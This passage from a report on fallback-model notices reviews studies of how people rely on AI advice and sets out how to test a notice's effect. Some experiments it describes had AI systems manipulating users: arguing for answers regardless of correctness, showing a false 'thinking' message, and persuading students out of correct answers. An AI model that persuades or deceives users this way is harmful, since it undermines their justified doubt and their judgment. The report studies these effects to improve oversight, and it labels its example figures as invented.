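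*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own performance tended to rely too little on AI advice. A tutorial with feedback helped these people judge themselves more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it could make reliance worse among people who had underrated themselves. Perhaps learning that they were better than they thought led them to override good advice, though this is a guess. The result is a reason not to give everyone the same lesson about their own ability.

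Training for a fallback should therefore cover the models as well as the user. A company could give new users five solved problems from their own field, ask them to judge an answer from each model, and then reveal which answers were right. The pharmacologist would learn where Opus does about as well as Fable and where it does worse. No experiment reviewed here tested such a tutorial. It would take perhaps 15 minutes and need replacing whenever the fallback model changed, so it would suit a laboratory that uses the product daily better than someone who triggers one fallback a year.

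### Adapt to how much the user trusts the system

An explanation that helps a doubtful user can harm a trusting one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried matching explanations to each user's level of trust. The system told users with low trust why its answer might be right, and gave users with high trust a counter-explanation, meaning reasons the answer might be wrong.

The participants were laypeople, who answered school science questions, and doctors, who diagnosed written cases. In every experiment but one, the researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice and confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

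Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both over-reliance and under-reliance. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The next table comes from the only experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which helped laypeople with the science questions. Low trust is a rating below 5, and high trust is a rating above 8.

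| Outcome | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each group had only 30 people, but the experiments with the simulated AI, including those with doctors, had results in the same direction. Always showing explanations worked less well. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis.

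Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test with laypeople, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though it added no information. Showing a 10-second "the AI is thinking" message before the advice when trust was low didn't help.

The method depends on knowing how much a user trusts the system, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from events such as the AI's recent successes and failures. Their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of about 0.5). No method scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means catching every such moment with no false alarms. A product that relied on these estimates would often give users the wrong kind of argument.

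Even accurate estimates of a user's trust would create a risk of manipulation. A system that can detect doubt and respond with a persuasive argument can be used to talk users into accepting its answers, even when their doubt is justified. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 64% of the time but sounded more confident than that, and it responded to low trust by arguing for its answer whether or not the answer was right. The message that the AI was thinking was also false, since no extra reasoning took place. Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulative uses and want companies to tell users when a system is modeling their trust. That is a sensible minimum, but companies should also let every user see the arguments on both sides, whatever their estimated trust.

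A fallback notice could avoid most of these problems. A user who has just had 20 good answers from Fable 5.2 probably trusts the conversation too much after a switch to Opus 5. The company knows when it has switched models, so it can give the user a reason for doubt at that moment without estimating their state of mind. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which involved a change of model.

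### Comparing the additions directly

Few studies compare several additions at once. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six of them on 108 people, who answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Everyone answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six additions.

| Addition | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's confidence level | Significant improvement |
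| Text explanation | The paper contradicts itself |
| Visual explanation | The paper contradicts itself |
| Chart of past performance by the user and the AI | Just short of significance |
| Asking users for their own confidence | No significant change |
| Questions from the AI that prompt reflection | No significant change |

The paper attributes an improvement to text explanations in its abstract but to visual ones in its results section. The finding that confidence levels helped is easier to believe because confidence scores also helped people in Behzad and colleagues' experiment.

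The ranking is still weak evidence. Each group had only 18 people, and the researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups. A significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the first group's addition was better. Participants had also considered each question three times by the last stage, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the questions.

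Designers can learn more about cognitive forcing from the early stages. Participants all answered alone before seeing any advice, and 203 of those first answers were right on questions where the AI was wrong. They abandoned 94 of the 203 (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion, so answering correctly first didn't protect them much from wrong advice.

### From a bare notice to a fuller one

The pharmacologist's notice can now go beyond naming the model. The bare version is:

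> Opus 5 wrote this answer, not Fable 5.2.

A fuller version names the part to check, supplies the means and offers another route. The test results and measurements in it are invented.

> Opus 5 wrote this answer, not Fable 5.2. An automated check flagged the topic but did not test whether the answer is correct. The claim that the second change keeps the drug soluble is worth checking, since Opus 5 was right about solubility 5 times in 10 in our tests. Measured solubility for three similar compounds appears beside the claim, with sources. If the data don't settle it, you could ask a medicinal chemist or test a small sample first. Your organization can also apply for access to a stronger model.

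| Addition | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A specific claim to check | Marking the faulty step prevented overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes | A company can identify risky claims well enough for this to help |
| Accuracy on that kind of claim | Accuracy for similar cases improved decisions in Behzad and colleagues' experiment | The same figure works for one claim within a long answer |
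| Data beside the claim | Sources improved reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and most of Warren and colleagues' participants opened documents in the same window | People will read the data as carefully in their daily work |
| "It did not test whether the answer is correct" | None | Users might otherwise take the safety check for a quality check |
| A person to ask, a test to run or a stronger model | None on notices | Users who reject an answer need a way to find a better one |

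Fok imagines an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can verify perfectly. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach only 55%. Both reject every wrong answer, but the second person must then rely on their own answer, which is wrong half the time. A chemist or a small test may therefore help a novice more than another warning would.

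The fuller notice is too long to show all at once. The first line and the claim to check should appear with the answer, with the data beside the claim, and the rest can open on a click. The notice doesn't require the pharmacologist to answer before seeing the system's answer, because the evidence on that conflicts, and users could come to complete a compulsory step at every fallback as automatically as they approve permission prompts.

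If the company hasn't tested which claims Opus 5 gets wrong, it should leave out the line about solubility and give the model's accuracy on drug-design questions instead. It can still put data beside every claim for which data exist.

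## Testing whether a notice calibrates reliance

Much of the pharmacologist's fuller notice rests on experiments about other things, so the company should test it before release.

### Deciding what the user should do

Testers should first write down how a well-informed user would respond to each restriction. If they wait for the results, they may be tempted to call any change an improvement.

| Restriction | What a well-informed user does | Mistakes to count |
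|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Looks for another legitimate route | Rewording the request again and again |
| Partial answer | Uses it and gets the rest elsewhere | Treating it as complete |
| Fallback | Checks claims that the weaker model often gets wrong | Accepting everything as before, or ignoring the answer |
| Saved web pages only | Checks facts that may have changed | Using an old price, or doubting a fact that can't change |
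| Required approval | Compares the action with the instructions | Approving an excessive action, or blocking a proper one |
| Account limit | Asks whoever can lift it | Rewording the request |

After a refusal there is no answer to accept, so testers can only measure what people do next. Fallbacks are harder to judge, because accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision. Suppose a participant would be right 50% of the time alone, Opus 5 is right 60% of the time, and nothing on the screen helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The participant does best by accepting every answer, even though that counts as 100% overreliance.

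Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide people's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the system is may be enough to correct reliance loss, but to reduce discrimination loss, people need a better way to check its answers or more reason to check them.

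At least some of the wrong answers in the test must therefore contain errors that participants could find. A few specialists can check the answers beforehand using all the available evidence, and their scores give a realistic upper limit on how well anyone could do.

### Four versions of the notice

The testers then assign participants at random to four groups, or arms, each of which sees one version.

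| Arm | What appears with an answer from Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| No notice | The answer alone |
| Notice | "Opus 5 wrote this answer, not Fable 5.2." |
| Notice with reason | The same, and "An automated check flagged the topic as biology that someone could misuse." |
| Notice with reason and check | The same, and "Compare the solubility claim with the measurements beside it." |

Each arm adds one element to the arm before it. But if only the last arm gets the measurements, the trial tests the measurements and the suggestion together. To separate their effects, the testers would have to give everyone the measurements.

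The company shouldn't run the first arm on its customers, since that would mean hiding a restriction from people doing real work. That arm needs volunteers who learn the truth afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and explained it at the end. After launch, the company can still compare notices on customers if every version discloses the restriction.

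Participants in all four arms should see the same answers, because the choice of cases can affect trust, as it did in Ventura and colleagues' study. The set needs both right and wrong answers from inside the restricted area, and both from outside it. For the pharmacologist, the outside tasks could be questions about statistics or scheduling that Fable 5.2 answered without a notice.

The outside tasks test for spillover, meaning an effect of the notice on answers that don't carry it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged news posts with true or false claims and human-made or AI-generated images. Some participants saw labels on the AI-generated images. Such a label identifies the image as AI-generated but doesn't show whether the claim is true, much as a fallback notice names the model but doesn't show whether the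 answer is right.

People used the labels as a sign of falsehood anyway. With labels, they rejected more false claims that had AI-generated images, but they also doubted more true claims with such images. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Testing only false posts with AI-generated images would have shown the benefit but neither harm.

Spillover can also make people more suspicious. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier research in which a general warning about misinformation made people doubt true headlines too. A fallback notice could raise or lower trust in Fable's answers, so the testers shouldn't assume a direction.

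### Measuring what people accept

The main results are the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that participants accept, inside and outside the restricted area. To find out whether the AI changed anyone's mind, testers also have to ask participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's, because a participant who accepts an answer may already have thought the same.

A simple measure of influence is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* defines as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they disagreed with it at first. It treats good and bad switches alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them with two ratios:

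- relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Neither is enough alone, because a person who never switches scores 1 for self-reliance, and someone who always switches scores 1 for AI reliance.

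Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with AI advice that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
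| Switched to wrong advice (100% minus self-reliance) | 28.1% | 30.5% |

People in the first group switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they hardly told the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. The researchers took this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, which seems unlikely given such similar rates. With the highlighted words, the difference between the rates grew from about 1.5 points to 8.3.

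This is weak evidence in favor of explanations. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant, the researchers didn't test the change in the difference, and people did no better with advice than they had alone.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer at first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains that if both are wrong and the person stays wrong, older measures count this as overreliance, while the ratios ignore it. A company should report both kinds of measure, since a pharmacologist who makes a useless molecule loses the same laboratory time whether or not they agreed with the AI at first.

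Asking for a first answer also changes the task, and experiments have had conflicting results on whether it makes people accept more or less wrong advice. The testers could ask only half the participants in each arm to answer first. They would calculate the ratios from that half and the ordinary acceptance rates from the other half, whose experience is closer to normal use. The ratios also work only if each answer is either right or wrong, so the testers would have to test a long reply one claim at a time.

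### What questionnaires miss

People's answers about how much they trust the system can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect. In the hotel review study, average trust barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), even though one group switched to the AI's correct advice more often. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

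*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, most of which supplemented behavioral measures with ratings such as confidence, trust and usefulness. It concludes that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, someone may highly rate a system that merely agrees with them.

People can also notice a system's mistakes and keep following it. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, 128 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The students were not told the correct answers during the conversations.

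| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Rating of how often it was wrong (1–7) | Adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 4.0 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 4.0 | 89% |

The students rated the always-right assistant as less often wrong, but its record made no difference to whether they adopted its answer to the fifth question. They had felt unsure about that question, which probably made them easier to persuade. A company that looked only at the ratings would have concluded that students were adjusting to the assistant's quality.

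Trust scales have some uses. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But scales differ in what they measure. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured emotional trust with items such as "I feel secure about relying on this assistant for my decision", and competent trust with items about whether the assistant's information was unbiased.

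Factual questions are more helpful for testing a notice. Testers can ask which model wrote the answer and whether the safety check tested the answer's accuracy. If people accepted too many wrong answers, their replies help show whether they missed the notice, misunderstood it, or understood it and accepted the answers anyway. These questions should come after the last task, because asking them earlier would draw attention to the notice.

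### A worked trial

Suppose participants see 100 answers from inside the restricted area, 70 right and 30 wrong. These invented results leave out the arm that gets only a reason.

| Version | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Gap between the rates | Sensitivity (d′) | Handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 63 (90%) | 18 (60%) | 30 points | 1.03 | 75 |
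| Notice | 56 (80%) | 15 (50%) | 30 points | 0.84 | 71 |
| Notice and check | 63 (90%) | 9 (30%) | 60 points | 1.81 | 84 |

The bare notice lowered the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 10 points each. The gap between them stayed at 30 points, so the notice lowered reliance without calibrating it. It prevented 3 wrong acceptances and caused 7 wrong rejections, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. When the notice included a suggested check, people accepted as many right answers as they did without a notice but half as many wrong ones, which doubled the gap.

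Participants with the bare notice accepted 71 of the 100 answers, and the model got 70 right, so comparing overall acceptance with overall accuracy would have hidden the problem.

The gap is easy to read but can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory that allows for this:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

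Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. By this measure, the bare notice made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the check made them much better.

### How many people the trial needs

Large effects take fewer answers to detect than small ones. By the usual statistical standards, testers need about 40 wrong answers per arm to detect a fall in their acceptance rate from 60% to 30%, and about 385 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. To detect a 10-point change in the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, they need about 530 of each per arm, if people accept 90% of right answers in both arms.

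These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each participant judges 10 wrong answers and the correlation between those judgments is 0.1, the testers need 1.9 times as many judgments (1 + 9 × 0.1). That raises the 385 judgments per arm to about 730, which requires 74 people per arm.

The two ratios require even more people because many cases don't count toward them. Participants in the hotel review study were right about 55% of the time when working alone, so each person probably supplied only about four cases for each ratio. Jones and colleagues planned their sample sizes by simulating the analysis with pilot data, which is the safest approach for such a complicated design. Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 342 people per group.

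### What to pay participants

Participants who earn the same whatever they decide have little reason to check anything. In their review of 97 papers on human-AI decisions, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, found 41 that mentioned a base payment and no bonus. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why this matters. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer without working on the problem if

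AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty).

Suppose a participant would be right 75% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time. If avoiding the effort of answering alone is worth 1 cent to the participant and a right answer earns 6 cents, with no penalty for a wrong one, they should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 58%. They therefore accept it, although they would be right more often alone. If a right answer earns 60 cents, the threshold rises to 73% and they do the work themselves.

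Paying people to work without an AI's help can slightly lower their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify objects in distorted photos. When paid only for right answers, participants accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the problem 50.5% of the time. A bonus for solving any photo independently cut this to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants chose the option to solve the photo themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Another group could earn the bonus only on photos where the AI had low confidence. They accepted the suggestion without trying 19.9% of the time, and their accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, although they also followed the AI less where it was better than people.

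Researchers testing a notice should therefore pay participants for right decisions and deduct money for wrong ones, roughly in proportion to the harm each mistake would do in real use. They shouldn't pay participants for checking or rejecting answers, because the payment could cause that behavior and make the notice appear to work.

### Repeated use and expertise

Most studies in the review measured one-off interactions, while the pharmacologist may see the notice every week. Repetition doesn't necessarily teach people when to rely on a system. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 420 students either learned the right answer after each question or didn't. Some discussed the questions with an assistant, which at the end tried to talk them out of a right answer they had felt sure about.

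| Assistant's earlier record | Talked out of the right answer, with feedback | Talked out of the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback followed the assistant much less if it had been wrong before, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. A trial that reveals the right answer after every task would therefore show participants how reliable the assistant is, which the product won't do, and could make any notice look more effective than it is. The main trial should withhold feedback unless users normally get it quickly.

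People may also stop reading the notice, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission prompts. The trial should therefore run over several days and compare the last session with the first.

Participants also need the right expertise. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. A suggestion to compare solubility data may help a medicinal chemist but not a novice, and an average over both would hide the difference. In the first conversation in Jones and colleagues' study, which was about a question students felt sure of, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they felt unsure about, it was about as persuasive either way. People probably need some knowledge of a subject to resist a bad argument about it, though feeling sure isn't the same as being an expert.

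### The cost of false alarms

A notice can be accurate about which model answered and still be a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, Opus 5 answers it, and that answer may well be right. In the worked trial, 70 of the 100 notices would appear on correct answers.

If each check takes 5 minutes, checking 100 answers takes 500 minutes and prevents 9 wrong acceptances, or about 56 minutes for each one prevented. That is worthwhile for a pharmacologist who would otherwise lose 10 hours in the laboratory. But if the model were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the checks would prevent only 1.5 wrong acceptances per 100 answers, at more than five hours each. Many experiments make the AI wrong half the time to collect enough errors, so their testers should recalculate the benefit using the product's real error rate.

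People may not be able to report how false alarms affect them. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), which scores AI systems for false alarms as well as missed dangers, cites research on public weather warnings in which a county's false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings but not how they perceived false alarms. The paper also cites research suggesting that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. The testers should therefore look for changes in behavior after a run of needless notices.

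*Farsight* (2024) quotes a definition from healthcare that links alarm fatigue to alarms that mostly give people nothing to act on. If the same is true of AI products, a notice that suggests a check should stay effective for longer than one that doesn't.

### Signals after launch

Once the notice is in use, the company no longer has a comparison group of users who don't see it, and it usually doesn't know which answers were right. It has to use indirect signals, all of which can be misleading.

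| Signal | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | The notice doesn't offer a useful next step | People also retry because the notice told them to edit the message |
| Switching back to the first model | Users noticed the change and want the stronger model | Users who missed the notice don't switch, so a low rate can look like satisfaction |
| Appeals | The classifier is flagging harmless work | Many people never appeal, and some who do are attackers |
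| Abandoned tasks | Users gave up | They may have sensibly gone to a colleague or another tool |
| Errors found later | Users are accepting wrong answers | Careful users find more errors, so a better notice can raise the count |

Users' complaints are also a poor guide to how many notices are mistaken. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 48.9% of people who saw only correct labels believed that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, compared with 52.8% of people who saw wrong labels.

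*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to AI answers in logs of 489,283 real exchanges. In 368,644 of these, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and 28.7% of those replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The study counted the rest as accepting, which means only that the user continued without expressing doubt. The logs don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so they can't be used to distinguish users who checked an answer and found it correct from those who never checked.

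The company can avoid some of these problems by regularly having specialists judge a random sample of answers, with users' permission. It should also ask those users whether they acted on the answers. In the worked trial, 21% of the accepted answers were wrong with the bare notice and 12.5% with the check. A sample of 200 accepted answers would estimate such a rate to within about 5 or 6 points. The sample should also include answers that users rejected, because users rarely complain after rejecting a right answer. It should include answers without a notice too, because spillover to those answers would otherwise go undetected.
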